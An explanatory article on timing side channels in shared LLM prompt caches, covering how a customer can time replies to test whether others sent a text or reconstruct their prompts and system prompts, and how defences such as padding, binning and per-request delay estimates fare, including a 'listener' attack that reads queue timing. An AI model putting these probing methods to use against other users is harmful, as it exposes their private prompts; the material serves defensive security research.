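# Hiding and Policing Timing Leaks in Shared Prompt Caches

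## What does a shared prompt cache reveal, and what must a defence hide?

A large language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. Companies that run these models for many customers keep some of the work done on one request and reuse it for later ones. When a new prompt opens with the same text as an earlier one, the service skips processing that text again and answers sooner. This is called prefix caching, and providers also sell it as prompt caching. OpenAI turns it on by default and charges up to 95% less for reused tokens.

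If several customers share one prompt cache, anyone who times a reply can learn that somebody else has recently sent a prompt with the same opening. Security researchers call this leak a timing side channel. Several defences leave the cache shared and try to hide the timing differences or catch the people measuring them.

### How a service reuses a prompt

The model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt and produces the first output token. In decoding, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time. For every prompt token, the model computes two sets of numbers, the key and value tensors, which it uses when processing later tokens. The serving software stores these tensors in GPU memory as the KV cache so that the model does not have to recompute them at each step.

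Most chat services stream their output, sending each token as soon as it is generated, so a customer can measure two delays. The time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending the request and receiving the first output token. It mostly reflects queueing and prefill (Yan and Zhang, 2026, *Mirage*). The inter-token latency is the gap between one streamed token and the next, and mostly reflects decoding speed.

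Requests that begin with the same tokens can share cached tensors because, in these models, the tensors for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cached prompt, "The quick brown fox jumps". A new prompt, "The quick brown fox runs", can reuse the first four words, but "A quick brown fox jumps" can reuse nothing because it differs at the first word.

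vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, looks for matches block by block. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a design document, the engine cuts a prompt into blocks of equal length and computes a fingerprint for each from its tokens and from the fingerprint of the block before. It looks up the blocks in order and stops at the first one it cannot find. Only full blocks count. With blocks of four tokens, a 14-token prompt that shares its first ten tokens with an earlier prompt reuses two blocks, or eight tokens. The third block agrees in only two of its four tokens, so the engine computes it and everything after it. In practice vLLM uses blocks of 16 tokens.

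### One miss and one hit

A request hits the cache when the engine finds the request's opening there and skips prefill for that part. It misses when the engine has to compute the opening. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) timed hits and misses through commercial services. Two accounts on OpenRouter, which relays requests to model providers, sent 4,096-token prompts of random letters to a model run by Fireworks.

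The attacking account first sent a prompt that nobody had sent before. Fireworks had to process all of it, and the first token arrived after 428 ms on average. The victim account then sent a different random prompt, and the attacking account followed with a prompt that had the same first 3,891 tokens. This time the first token arrived after 386 ms on average. Fahey collected 250 such pairs, and a difference this clear would arise by chance about four times in 10<sup>15</sup>. When the same test was sent directly to Fireworks, with a separate key for each account, the averages were 374 ms for a miss and 379 ms for the attempted hit, and the difference was not significant.

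The size of the gap varies. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) ran an eight-billion-parameter model on their own server and found that a hit saved 68 ms for 1,024 tokens and about 300 ms for 4,096. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that longer shared openings and larger models widen the gap, while faster GPUs narrow it. Under heavy load, queueing delays obscure the gap until the TTFTs of hits and misses look almost alike. Network delay adds further noise. In one of Fahey's tests, on the provider Groq, hits were slower on average than misses (766 ms against 460 ms), although Groq's usage data confirmed that it had reused the prompt. A single fast reply is therefore weak evidence of a hit on a busy public service, though it is much stronger evidence on a quiet one.

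### The attacker is an ordinary customer

An attacker needs only an account to read this signal. They submit a text that another customer may have sent and time the response. Such a request is called a probe. Gu and colleagues point out that setting the output limit to one token makes the total response time equal to the TTFT.

NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* gives the example of a travel assistant. One user asks for an itinerary for Orlando in August. Another user tries Atlanta in June, then Orlando in June, July and August. The replies get faster when the city matches the first user's request, and faster again when the month also matches.

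Researchers differ in what else they assume about the attacker. Sun and Xiao assume a few ordinary accounts within the provider's rate limits and no knowledge of other customers' traffic. Yan and Zhang also assume the attacker can flood the cache with unrelated requests to push old entries out, and can observe every gap in the streamed reply. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, describe two attackers. One is a customer of a model provider who wants the hidden instructions, or system prompt, of a competitor's application. The other is a user of an application whose developer sends everyone's requests through one account, and who wants to know what the other users have asked.

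A cache hit shows that some tenant (a customer account that shares the cache) sent the text within the retention period, but not which tenant. Sun and Xiao cite provider figures for that period of about five minutes to 24 hours. Many services cache nothing below a minimum length, and *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports observed minimums of 256 and 1,024 tokens. It also examines 17 public prompt openings from coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. Each supplied at least 1,559 predictable tokens before any private content began, so an attacker can meet these minimums by copying the public part and guess only what comes next.

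### Why customers still share caches

Large providers have mostly stopped sharing caches between unrelated customers. Gu and colleagues audited 17 providers in September and October 2024 and found that seven shared caches among all users. At least five providers then made changes. OpenAI now keeps caches within an organisation, Microsoft within an Azure subscription, and Google Cloud keeps those for Anthropic's Claude models within a project.

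Customers can still share a cache on self-hosted engines and behind relays, which serve many people through one account, so that the provider sees a single customer. The self-hosted engine vLLM can isolate caches with a salt, a value mixed into the first block's fingerprint so that only requests with the same salt match. But the operator has to opt in, and tenants can then no longer reuse each other's cache entries. Sun and colleagues tested 28 model labels on the relay OpenRouter and found that one account could read another's cache state on 12 of them, which accounted for 33.7% of the eligible token volume. They also ran five open-source relay programs, and none separated its customers by default. Careful configuration may not be enough, because Anthropic separates caches by workspace on its own service but allows an organisation only 100 workspaces. A relay with more customers than that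 has to put some of them together unless it marks each customer's prompts itself so that they don't match.

### Testing for a text and recovering one

An attacker may want to know only whether a given text is in the cache. This is a membership test, and one probe can be enough. For example, a hit on a purported leak of a company's system prompt indicates that the prompt is genuine and in use, and a hit on a confidential document shows that someone in the sharing group is working with it.

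A more ambitious attack is to reconstruct a prompt whose beginning the attacker already knows. The attacker appends one candidate continuation after another, keeps the one that hits the cache, and repeats the process from there. Pennas and colleagues give the example of a support assistant whose prompts contain a customer's name. The attacker tries likely first names until one hits, then tries surnames. Song and colleagues needed about 111 queries for each token they recovered.

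Sun and colleagues list four conditions that must hold over so many probes. The signal must separate competing continuations, the true continuation must be among the candidates, the service must keep sending the probes to the server that holds the victim's entry, and that entry must stay in the cache throughout. On one production route, they recovered eight consecutive positions of a test secret by reading the cached-token counts that the service reported instead of timing it. Elsewhere, at least one of these conditions failed, though the membership test still worked.

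A provider that counts probes, or looks for their pattern, can detect a reconstruction over dozens or hundreds of requests, but a membership test may need only one. Evidence that a defence works against reconstruction therefore doesn't show that it stops a customer with one good guess.

### A probe stores its own text

Probing also changes the cache. vLLM adds each full block to the cache as soon as it allocates the block, whoever sent the request. A probe that misses therefore leaves its candidate in the cache, and if the attacker sends the same text again, it gets a hit whatever the victim did. Appending a different ending does not prevent this self-caching, because the candidate's own blocks are already cached.

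An attacker therefore gets only one clean reading per candidate and cannot simply average repeated measurements to reduce noise. Song and colleagues cleared their own entries with batches of irrelevant requests, but this can also evict the victim's entry. This method suits text that is sent repeatedly, such as the system prompt of a busy application, better than a question asked once.

Self-caching can mislead researchers too, so Sun and colleagues use four requests to test whether two users, Alice and Bob, share a cache. Alice sends a fresh random text, Bob sends the same text, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends an unrelated one. If they share a cache, the requests miss, hit, hit and miss in that order. If their caches are separate, Bob's first request also misses. Alice's repeat confirms that caching is working, and Bob's last request rules out a service that reports a hit on everything. When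 reconstructing a victim's text, they add a control run with only the attacker's own requests, to avoid mistaking a wrong candidate cached by an earlier probe for the victim's text.

### How researchers measure the leak

Suppose an attacker times six probes, one for each candidate. Replies for the three cached candidates start after 380, 390 and 410 ms, and replies for the three uncached ones start after 400, 430 and 440 ms. The attacker guesses "cached" for any reply that starts in under 395 ms.

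Advantage is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache, minus the probability of giving that answer when it is not. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a rule that is always right. Here the rule catches two of three cached texts and raises no false alarms, so its advantage is 2/3 − 0, or 0.67. A threshold of 415 ms would catch all three but also flag one in three uncached texts, so its advantage would be 1 − 1/3, also 0.67.

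AUC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen hit is faster than a randomly chosen miss. The six timings form nine pairs of one hit and one miss, and the hit is faster in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. No fixed formula converts an AUC into an advantage, so it is hard to compare a paper that reports one with a paper that reports the other.

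Attack success rate measures a whole attack, as the share of secrets the attacker recovers within a given number of guesses. It depends on the quality and number of the guesses as well as on the leak. Yan and Zhang ran a known timing attack against an undefended server with a 14-billion-parameter model. The attack recovered 21.6% of the hidden tokens within 100 guesses and 92.4% within 1,000, although each probe leaked no more with the larger number of guesses. On a 1.8-billion-parameter model, where prefill is short and the timing gap is small, the same attack had a success rate of 6.2%.

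Even an attack with a high advantage can give unreliable positive answers. Sun and Xiao built an attack that almost never missed a cached text up to half of the server's capacity, and they bounded its false-alarm rate at 0.61%. If one candidate in 100 is in the cache, a positive answer is right at least 62% of the time. If one in 1,000 is, that minimum falls to 14%. The attack is therefore much more useful to someone testing a short list of plausible texts than to someone with little idea of what is cached.

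### What counts as hidden

Most published defences aim to make a probe that hits look like a probe that misses. Sun and Xiao argue for a stricter standard, taken from noninterference, an older idea in computer security. They compare a hit world, where the victim has sent the secret text, with an otherwise identical miss world, where the victim has sent an equally long text that nobody else uses. The attacker then probes for the secret. A defence hides the hit completely only if everything that tenants observe from then on follows the same probability distribution in both worlds. This includes the arrival time and content of every token of every later request, the usage report, the bill and any refusal.

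A defence can partly meet the standard. The best advantage an attacker can achieve within the rate limits equals the total variation distance between the two worlds, which is the largest difference in any one event's probability between them. A provider can decide to tolerate a small distance, but it must include quiet periods when calculating that distance, because an attacker may wait for one.

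A bound on membership tests also limits reconstruction. Suppose the candidates have equal length and differ only in *d* segments that fill whole blocks, and the attacker's advantage in a membership test is at most ε for each segment. Sun and Xiao prove that if the service reads content only through cache lookups, the attacker guesses the secret with probability at most *p* + (1 − *p*) × 2*d*ε, where *p* is the chance that the best guess is right without any probing. For ten equally likely names in one segment and an advantage of 0.05, the bound is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19. A defence that prevents reconstruction may still allow membership tests.

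Yan and Zhang set a narrower goal. Once their defence has engaged, the timing of a probe's whole reply, from the first token through every later gap, should look like a miss. They leave token counts out of scope. A provider can meet this goal and still reveal the hit through a bill or the timing of another request. Most test results for these defences concern the probe's own reply, so a score near chance shows only that this one signal is weak.

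### The defences

Padding holds a finished response until a chosen time, so that a hit appears as slow as a miss. Random delays blur the timing gap between hits and misses. Concealment hides cached-token counts and related clues, such as discounts and the order of replies, from the customer. Rate limits restrict how many probes an attacker can send before the cached text expires. Detection involves flagging customers who try many variants of one text, then slowing or blocking them.

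## Can a cache hit be delayed until it looks like a miss?

Gu and colleagues suggest delaying the reply to a cache hit until it looks like a miss. Customers lose the faster response, but the provider still benefits because the GPU skips the prefill and can serve other requests during the delay.

*InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on these attacks, similarly proposed making every response take the same time, adding random delays, or switching off streaming so that customers cannot time individual tokens. Switching off streaming does little by itself, because an attacker who limits the output to one token can still measure the TTFT.

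The delay also has to be reflected in every timing the customer can read. Gu and colleagues could obtain server-side timings from more than half of the services they tested, often from undocumented header fields. If a gateway delays the reply but passes on the original timing in a header, the attacker can read it there.

### Why the average miss is a poor target

If the provider releases nothing before the average miss time, slower misses still arrive later than hits. In the earlier example of six probes, the hits start after 380, 390 and 410 ms and the misses after 400, 430 and 440 ms, so the average miss takes 423 ms. With that release time, all three hits and the fastest miss arrive at 423 ms, but the other two misses still arrive at 430 and 440 ms.

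An attacker who answers "cached" whenever a reply arrives at 423 ms identifies every hit and wrongly flags one miss in three. The attacker's advantage is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, the same as with no defence, even though the hits are now 30 ms slower on average. If the provider releases nothing before 440 ms, all six replies arrive together and the advantage drops to 0. This delays hits by 47 ms on average and misses by 17 ms.

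The same reasoning works for any number of requests. If every hit is ready by the release time, the attacker's advantage equals the share of misses that are not ready by then. Releasing at the median miss time leaves an advantage of 0.5, and releasing at the 97th percentile leaves 0.03. The provider must also hold fast misses until the release time. If it held only the hits, they would all arrive at a moment when few misses do, and that timing would identify them.

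Delaying hits to match the slowest misses can add a lot of latency. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, point out that miss times on a real service can have a long tail, with a few requests taking far longer than the rest. An attacker needs only a difference between the distributions of hit and miss times, not exact latencies, so a provider may have to delay hits to a high percentile of the miss times.

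### How Mirage chooses the release time

Mirage, which Yan and Zhang built into the serving engine SGLang, applies the delay in a gateway between the engine and the customer. By default, it starts padding as soon as someone tries a second continuation of a sensitive opening shortly after the first. From then on, it pads every request that begins with that opening, whether the request hits or misses the cache.

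A miss takes longer when the prompt is long or the server is busy, so a fixed release time would not work. Mirage instead keeps a rolling record of how long recent requests took when they reused nothing from the cache. It fits a straight line to these times and estimates that a prompt of *L* tokens will take about *a* + *bL*, where *a* covers overheads such as tokenisation and scheduling, and *b* is the prefill time for each extra token.

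Half or so of all misses take longer than the line predicts. Mirage measures how far each recent miss lies from the line and takes the 97th percentile of these differences, *Q*. It adds *Q* to the predicted time and increases the total by a safety margin of 20%. A random extra of up to 10 ms keeps replies from all arriving at exactly the same moment:

release time = 1.2 × (*a* + *bL* + *Q*) + random extra

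Suppose *a* is 50 ms, *b* is 0.2 ms per token and *Q* is 40 ms. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the line predicts 250 ms and the release time is 1.2 × 290, or 348 ms, before the random extra. A hit ready after 120 ms waits another 228 ms. A miss ready after 300 ms waits 48 ms, and one ready after 400 ms goes out at once.

The rule also works against attacks that recover a prompt piece by piece. In these attacks, even a wrong guess usually reuses the part of the prompt the attacker already knows, so it is faster than a complete miss. Mirage bases the release time on the full prompt length, so right and wrong guesses both wait until the same target time.

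An attacker could try to lower the release time by flooding the server with quick requests. Yan and Zhang argue that this would be difficult, because the record includes only complete misses, each of which needs a full prefill, and the line already allows for short prompts. Flooding the server to slow it down would raise the release time. That would not expose a hit, but anyone whose requests Mirage was padding would wait longer. Yan and Zhang support their argument with tests under changing load, but they do not report an attack aimed at the estimate.

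### Why the whole stream has to move

The model keeps generating while the gateway holds its first token. Suppose the engine in the example produces a token every 30 ms. By the release time of 348 ms, the hit that was ready after 120 ms has eight tokens waiting, and the miss that was ready after 300 ms has two. If the gateway delays only the first token, the customer receives all the waiting tokens in a burst. The TTFTs match, but the customer can tell from the size of the burst how long the gateway held the reply.

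Mirage avoids the burst by calculating the delay once and adding it to every token. The hit's first three tokens, which were ready after 120, 150 and 180 ms, now arrive after 348, 378 and 408 ms, still 30 ms apart. Because the delay does not build up, the reply finishes 228 ms late however long it is.

### Cheaper release rules

Holding every reply until the slow tail makes most hits wait longer than a typical miss. Yan and Zhang therefore tried three rules that pick a random release time for each reply, so that padded hits would be spread out much like misses. The first rule draws from all recent misses, the second from only the slowest 30%, and the third from the slow part of a log-normal curve (a lopsided bell curve) fitted to the recent misses.

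To test the rules, the researchers took 20 timings of each candidate and summarised them with eight statistics, including the mean, the fastest time and the 90th percentile. They then trained a simple classifier to separate hits from misses. With no defence, it reached an AUC of 0.96. Because the researchers controlled the cache's contents, they could repeat a measurement without the self-caching problem that an outside attacker faces.

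| Release rule | AUC (0.5 is guessing) | Average pad |
|---|---|---|
| Hold until the slow tail (Mirage) | 0.53 ± 0.01 | 35 ms |
| Draw from the slowest 30% of misses | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 12 ms |
| Draw from the fitted curve | 0.58 ± 0.10 | 23 ms |
| Draw from all recent misses | 0.67 ± 0.04 | 10 ms |

Padding hits to times drawn from all recent misses still leaked, because some padded hits came out too early. The server had to process each missed prompt in the test from the beginning, which took longer than the average recent miss. Drawing from the slowest 30% came close to Mirage's average score with about a third of the delay, but the results varied, and the channel reopened on some runs. A short record of recent traffic contains few very slow misses, so it represents the tail poorly.

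Each rule had only three runs, too few to rank the two in the middle. Small differences in AUC also mean little here. In a separate test on a 1.8-billion-parameter model, Mirage's default settings scored 0.58, but two settings with less padding scored lower, at 0.52 and 0.54. Yan and Zhang also flip any score below 0.5 to the same distance above 0.5, so even a classifier guessing at random will average slightly more than 0.5. The more reliable finding is that holding replies to the tail gave nearly the same result each time.

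### Can the rest of the reply reveal the hit?

The classifier in that comparison used only the TTFT. Yan and Zhang also built three kinds of classifier that used both the TTFT and the gaps between tokens, recording the arrival times of 16 output tokens. They sent the same probe every time and changed only what was in the cache, so that differences in the generated text could not help the classifiers. In the miss condition, the shared opening was still cached and only the attacker's guess was missing, as in a real reconstruction.

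| Model and defence | TTFT only | Gaps only | TTFT and gaps | Raw timings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, none | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 8 billion parameters, Mirage | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 14 billion parameters, none | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 14 billion parameters, Mirage | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The scores are AUCs. Mirage lowered all of them substantially, though those for the larger model remained somewhat above chance. These tests handled one request at a time, which gives the attacker the clearest possible timing. With up to 16 requests in progress and background traffic, the scores against Mirage stayed between 0.53 and 0.58.

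The results for the gaps between tokens are hard to explain. Mirage adds the same delay to every token, so it leaves the gaps unchanged. A classifier that uses only the gaps should therefore do as well with Mirage as without it, yet on the smaller model its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.53. Yan and Zhang credit the way the release time follows the current load, but the release time affects only when the reply starts. Until somebody explains the drop, operators would be wise to repeat the test on their own servers, because delaying every token equally cannot hide any difference in the gaps between hits and misses.

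### How much can still leak?

Yan and Zhang prove an upper limit on the advantage that a single padded probe can give:

advantage ≤ (1 − *q*) + estimation error + share of slow hits

Here *q* is the quantile that Mirage aims for, 0.97 by default. A hit and a miss look the same if both are ready before the release time. The term 1 − *q* covers the 3% of misses that should take longer than the release time. The estimation error covers mistakes in estimating how long misses take, and the last term covers hits that aren't ready by the release time, perhaps because the server is busy. If the estimate were off by 0.02 and one hit in 100 arrived late, the limit would be 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01, or 0.06.

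The limit assumes that an attacker who knows the TTFT learns nothing more from the gaps between tokens. The unexplained result puts that in doubt. The limit also covers only the timing of the reply to the probe.

Yan and Zhang estimate from the AUC of 0.53 that the actual leakage is about 0.06 bits per probe, so an attacker would need about 17 padded probes to learn one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. This estimate is rough because their formula calls for the classifier's accuracy, but they used its AUC. A better classifier might also find more leakage. By the same formula, the highest score against Mirage in the whole-stream tests, 0.63, gives 0.26 bits per probe, or about four probes per bit.

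An attacker could learn more from a small leak by repeating the probe. In the worst case, an advantage of 0.06 per probe could grow to 0.71 after 20 independent readings, but the classifier that scored 0.53 already had 20 readings of each candidate. Self-caching would make it hard for a real attacker to collect that many.

Complete attacks almost always failed against Mirage. On the 14-billion-parameter model, one attack recovered 92.4% of hidden tokens from an undefended server but only 0.2% with Mirage. Another attack guessed a patient's name and medical condition from lists of 500 each, and its success rate fell from 59.4% to 0.4%. However, neither attack is a membership test, and Mirage does not pad the first guess.

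### What padding costs the customer

On the 8-billion-parameter model, the reply to a sensitive prompt began after about 150 ms on an ordinary cache hit. When Yan and Zhang padded every sensitive request, the reply to the same prompt began after 417 ms, nearly three times as long. Mirage served an ordinary first request in 150 ms and extended the wait to 418 ms only during an attack.

The average added delay therefore depends on how often the provider pads requests. If it pads one sensitive request in 20, the average wait rises by 267/20, or about 13 ms. If it pads all of them, the average wait rises by 267 ms.

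Chu and colleagues reject padding largely because of this delay. They cite earlier work in which caching cut the TTFT by up to 73%, and argue that padding hits to the slow tail would remove most of that gain. They also warn that padding can raise the 95th- and 99th-percentile TTFTs, which many operators watch closely. For example, if 97 of every 100 requests hit the cache, the 95th-percentile TTFT is normally that of a hit. If the provider pads every request, the 95th percentile rises to the TTFT of an unusually slow miss.

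This is a convincing argument against permanent padding. Yan and Zhang's own figures show that customers lose the whole benefit of the cache and wait somewhat longer than they would for a typical miss. Mirage avoids most of this delay by padding rarely, but its protection then depends on recognising an attack in time. The objection concerns only the delay customers experience. The GPU time that a hit saves remains available for other work, so a cache with padding can still help a busy service handle more requests.

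The size of the delay is hard to predict, because Yan and Zhang's figures vary more than tenfold. On the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the default pad averaged 28 ms in the test of different settings, but in another test padding added 432 ms to a hit, raising its time from 44 to 476 ms. On the 8-billion-parameter model, padding added 267 ms in the comparison above but only 62 ms (from 25 to 87 ms) when many ordinary users shared one opening.

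Model size cannot explain this, since the smallest and largest delays come from the same model. The pad is the release time minus the time the hit took. It grows when the hit skips more prefill, and when recent misses have been slow or erratic. It can also be large just after start-up, when Mirage has too few misses to work from and uses cautious default times. Yan and Zhang do not separate these effects. They also tested only models of up to 14 billion parameters, each on one NVIDIA A40 GPU. A provider with different hardware or longer prompts would have to measure the delay itself.

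### Releasing replies at fixed times

A simpler design divides time into equal bins and releases each reply at the end of the bin in which it becomes ready. *Mitigação de Ataques de Canal Lateral Temporal em Sistemas de Serving* (Fonseca, Brezolin and Nogueira, 2026) chooses the bin width from the gap between hit and miss times measured when the server starts, and applies the same rule to both.

They tested the bins against a version of the token-by-token attack by Song and colleagues. On an undefended model with three billion parameters, the attack recovered 390 of 500 tokens, or 78%, with no false identifications. With the bins, it recovered none, even though the attacker sent 2,400 queries for each token. The researchers did not measure how much longer ordinary users had to wait, and they left tests with other bin widths and concurrent traffic for later work.

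How well bins hide cache hits depends heavily on where the bins end. In the example with six probes, suppose they end at 320, 420 and 520 ms. All three hits and the fastest miss go out at 420 ms, and the two slower misses go out at 520 ms. The attacker's advantage is still 0.67, and the two groups are now 100 ms apart, which is easier to measure over a noisy network than the original gap. If the bins end at 300, 450 and 600 ms instead, all six replies go out at 450 ms and the advantage is 0.

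Even well-placed bins can stop working when the load changes if they are fixed at start-up. If a queue adds 30 ms to every request, the hits in the example are ready after 410, 420 and 440 ms and the misses after 430, 460 and 470 ms. Two misses now cross the boundary at 450 ms, and the advantage returns to 0.67. Prompt length causes the same problem, because a longer shared opening widens the gap between a hit and a miss.

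An attacker may also be able to exploit the boundaries between bins. *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) describes a program whose secrets fell into ten groups that could be told apart by running time. With the running times placed into two bins, an attacker who saw only those times could distinguish two groups. But an attacker who could see how the time changed with the public input could still distinguish seven.

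With a prompt cache, the attacker controls the length of the probe. They could time random prompts to find the length at which a miss just crosses a bin boundary, then add filler after the candidate text to bring the probe to that length. A hit would finish before the boundary and a miss after it, so one probe might be enough to distinguish them. Fonseca and colleagues did not test this attack. Wider bins would reduce the number of boundaries, but removing them all would require a single bin that covered every prompt the service accepts. Mirage is less exposed to this attack because its release time rises smoothly with prompt length.

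Another way to avoid boundaries is to fix the release time before the computation starts. In *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025), the client chooses a time from a public list and the server holds the result until then, so someone watching the network learns nothing about the computation from the release time. This would not suit a shared prompt cache without changes, because the attacker is the client and could choose a time late enough for a hit but too early for a miss. The provider would have to choose the time itself and make it late enough for almost every miss.

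### Estimating the delay for each request

All of these rules delay hits based on a general estimate of how long a miss takes, with extra time to allow for unusually slow misses. If the provider knew exactly how long each request would have taken without the cache, it could release the hit at that moment without the extra wait, and hits would have the same spread of times as real misses. Sun and Xiao prove that, for a broad class of scheduling methods, the extra wait is unavoidable without this knowledge. The provider must also apply the extra wait to every request that could have hit another customer's text, whether or not it did.

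*Isonomy* (2026) tries to calculate the delay separately for each request. It defines a request's "miss twin" as the same request with its hits on other groups' text turned into misses and all other traffic unchanged. The aim is to release the first token when the twin's would have appeared. The customer still waits as long as a miss would take, but no longer has to wait as long as an unusually slow miss.

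Services that run several copies of a model make this harder. Their routers often send a request to the copy that has already cached its opening, so a hit may join a different queue than a miss would have. An estimate of the miss's response time based only on the copy that served the hit can then be wrong, however well it predicts prefill time. In the *Isonomy* experiments, when a new copy joined such a service, a single probe could detect a hit despite a defence that treated each copy separately. Padding could compensate, but in a replay of recorded traffic, bringing every upper bound on the leakage down to 0.10 or less added 0.83 to about 2 seconds per request.

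## Where else does the saved time show up?

A padded cache hit still saves GPU time, which the engine uses for other requests. Sun and Xiao found that a hit shortens the wait for every request queued behind it, including requests unrelated to the cached text.

An attacker can exploit this by sending a probe followed by listeners, which are short requests unrelated to the candidate text. If the replies to the listeners come early, the probe probably hit the cache. Padding a hit disguises only the reply to the probe, which the attacker can ignore.

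### How one hit moves the whole queue

In each step, a serving engine selects a batch of requests, runs the model once and releases the resulting tokens. A token budget limits how many tokens the engine can process in one step. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, the engine first schedules the replies it is already generating, then spends the rest of the budget on waiting prompts, splitting any prompt that does not fit.

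*Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (2024) presented this splitting, called chunked prefill, as a way to process long prompts with little delay to replies in progress. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) explains that without chunking, every reply in progress stalls until a long prefill ends.

The engine never leaves the GPU idle while requests are waiting, and it normally takes them in order of arrival. Sun and Xiao examined ten schedulers from widely used engines. All ten worked in steps and used arrival order by default. Where the engine set a fixed default budget, it was between 768 and 16,384 tokens. SGLang's *Server Arguments* also lists arrival order as the default.

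Suppose an engine has a budget of 2,000 tokens per step, and a full step lasts 150 ms. A probe of 2,500 tokens arrives, followed immediately by request A with 1,500 tokens and requests B and C with 2,000 each. The first 2,000 tokens of the probe are already in the cache if it is a cache hit, but the engine has to compute them if it is a miss.

| Step ends after | Miss world | Hit world |
|---|---|---|
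| 150 ms | First 2,000 tokens of the probe | Last 500 tokens of the probe, all of A |
| 300 ms | Last 500 tokens of the probe, all of A | All of B |
| 450 ms | All of B | All of C |
| 600 ms | All of C | Nothing left to do |

A reply starts at the end of the step that completes its prompt. All four replies therefore start 150 ms earlier in the hit world, although A, B and C missed the cache in both worlds. The hit saves the GPU 150 ms of work, but the four requests together wait 600 ms less because each request in the queue gets the full saving.

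Sun and Xiao prove that this lead lasts until the engine runs out of work. The proof covers an engine that holds only the attacker's requests, each for one output token.

Steps can also magnify a very small saving. Suppose only 16 tokens of a probe are in the cache, and the rest of the probe and request A exactly fill the first step. If those 16 tokens were not cached, the engine would have to compute them too, and the last 16 tokens of A would move into the second step. They take only about 1 ms to compute, but A's reply would start a whole step late. They would also push the end of B into the third step, and so on down the queue. The probe finishes in the first step either way, so its own timing reveals almost nothing.

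### Four places where a saving surfaces

Sun and Xiao list four places where customers might notice that somebody's request hit the cache:

- The hit request finishes sooner, and its bill may show a discount.
- Requests behind it start and finish earlier.
- Shared state changes. Other cached data may stay longer, for example, so a customer may find that one of their own entries has survived.
- The hardware behaves differently. The GPU rests for the time the hit saved and then runs faster for a while. In one small benchmark, the five steps after such a rest ran about 45 ms faster.

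Making the hit request look like a miss deals only with the first of these. The listeners use the second, and Sun and Xiao studied the other two only in particular defences. One of these defences, CacheSolidarity by Pennas and colleagues, flags blocks that several customers have used. Those flags are shared state too, and Sun and Xiao could read them with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

Other evidence suggests that customers can observe shared state through their own timings. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that the inter-token latency of an ordinary request rises with the total KV cache in use on the server.

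The list may also be incomplete. Some newer models combine the usual attention with a mechanism that takes less compute and keeps a running summary of the text. When Sun and Xiao ran such a model on vLLM, a request took 11 to 25 ms longer if another account had cached its opening, even though the request reused nothing. vLLM had paused at the end of the cached part to save the summary. A defence that only slows down hits would not hide this signal, because here the cached text delays the reply.

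### Listeners on an idle server

Sun and Xiao first measured the effect on a vLLM server with no other traffic, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA L40S GPU. They put 16 listeners behind a probe. When 1,024 tokens of the probe were in the cache, every listener finished 68 to 69 ms earlier than when those tokens were not cached.

They then tried a hit of only 16 tokens, the smallest that vLLM can register, and sized the listeners so that the hit determined which step each one finished in. With the hit, seven of the eight listeners finished 156 to 162 ms earlier, a full step on that GPU. The eighth finished about 30 ms earlier, because without the hit its leftover tokens ran in a short step of their own.

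Timing the probe itself would have given an attacker an advantage of only 0.07 on this hit, while the listeners gave 0.987. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, the advantages were 0.16 and 0.980. A hit too small to time directly can therefore still be easy to detect from the requests behind it, at least when the server is quiet.

SGLang showed the same behaviour, even though it handles prefill and decoding in separate batches. Cache hits of 256 to 4,096 tokens made its listeners' timings 9 to 389 ms earlier, with an advantage of 0.957 to 0.983.

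A cache hit also speeds up other replies already in progress. vLLM runs prefill and decoding in the same step, so a long prefill slows every reply being generated. With 16 replies streaming when the probe arrived, their next six tokens came 8 to 279 ms sooner if the probe hit, again for hits of 256 to 4,096 tokens. The advantage was about 0.985. A customer partway through receiving a reply can therefore see the effect of someone else's cache hit in the gaps between tokens.

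### Listeners on a busy server

Other customers' requests make waiting times unpredictable, so on a busy server the attacker learns little from a listener's time alone. The attacker can count steps instead. Listeners that finish in the same step receive their first tokens together, and the attacker can see from these groups where one step ended and the next began. Queueing delays all the listeners but doesn't change how they are grouped. If the probe misses the cache, it adds work between the listeners ahead of it and those behind it, which moves the next boundary.

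To test this, Sun and Xiao replayed a public record of 2023 conversations on Microsoft's Azure service. At half the server's capacity, two to three new requests arrived per second and about 40 to 50 were in progress. Using a single probe and its listeners, they identified cached texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens with an advantage of 0.980 to 1.000.

These figures come from the second and third of three runs. In the first, the listeners read 256-token texts poorly, with an advantage of 0.50 on an idle server, because the researchers had arranged the listeners badly. They fixed the arrangement, collected new data, and then repeated the whole test with every setting frozen. Each combination of load and text length had only 37 to 66 trials per world, but every 90% confidence interval had a lower bound of at least 0.94.

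Timing the probe itself was much less effective under the same load. For a 1,024-token text, its advantage was between −0.03 and 0.19 at a quarter and half of capacity. In the second run, the median TTFTs of hits and misses differed by 1 to 16 ms, while individual times varied by 43 to 91 ms. Only 4,096-token texts remained easy to detect this way, with an advantage of 0.79 to 0.97. Queueing noise therefore protects somewhat against an attacker who times the probe, but very little against one who counts steps.

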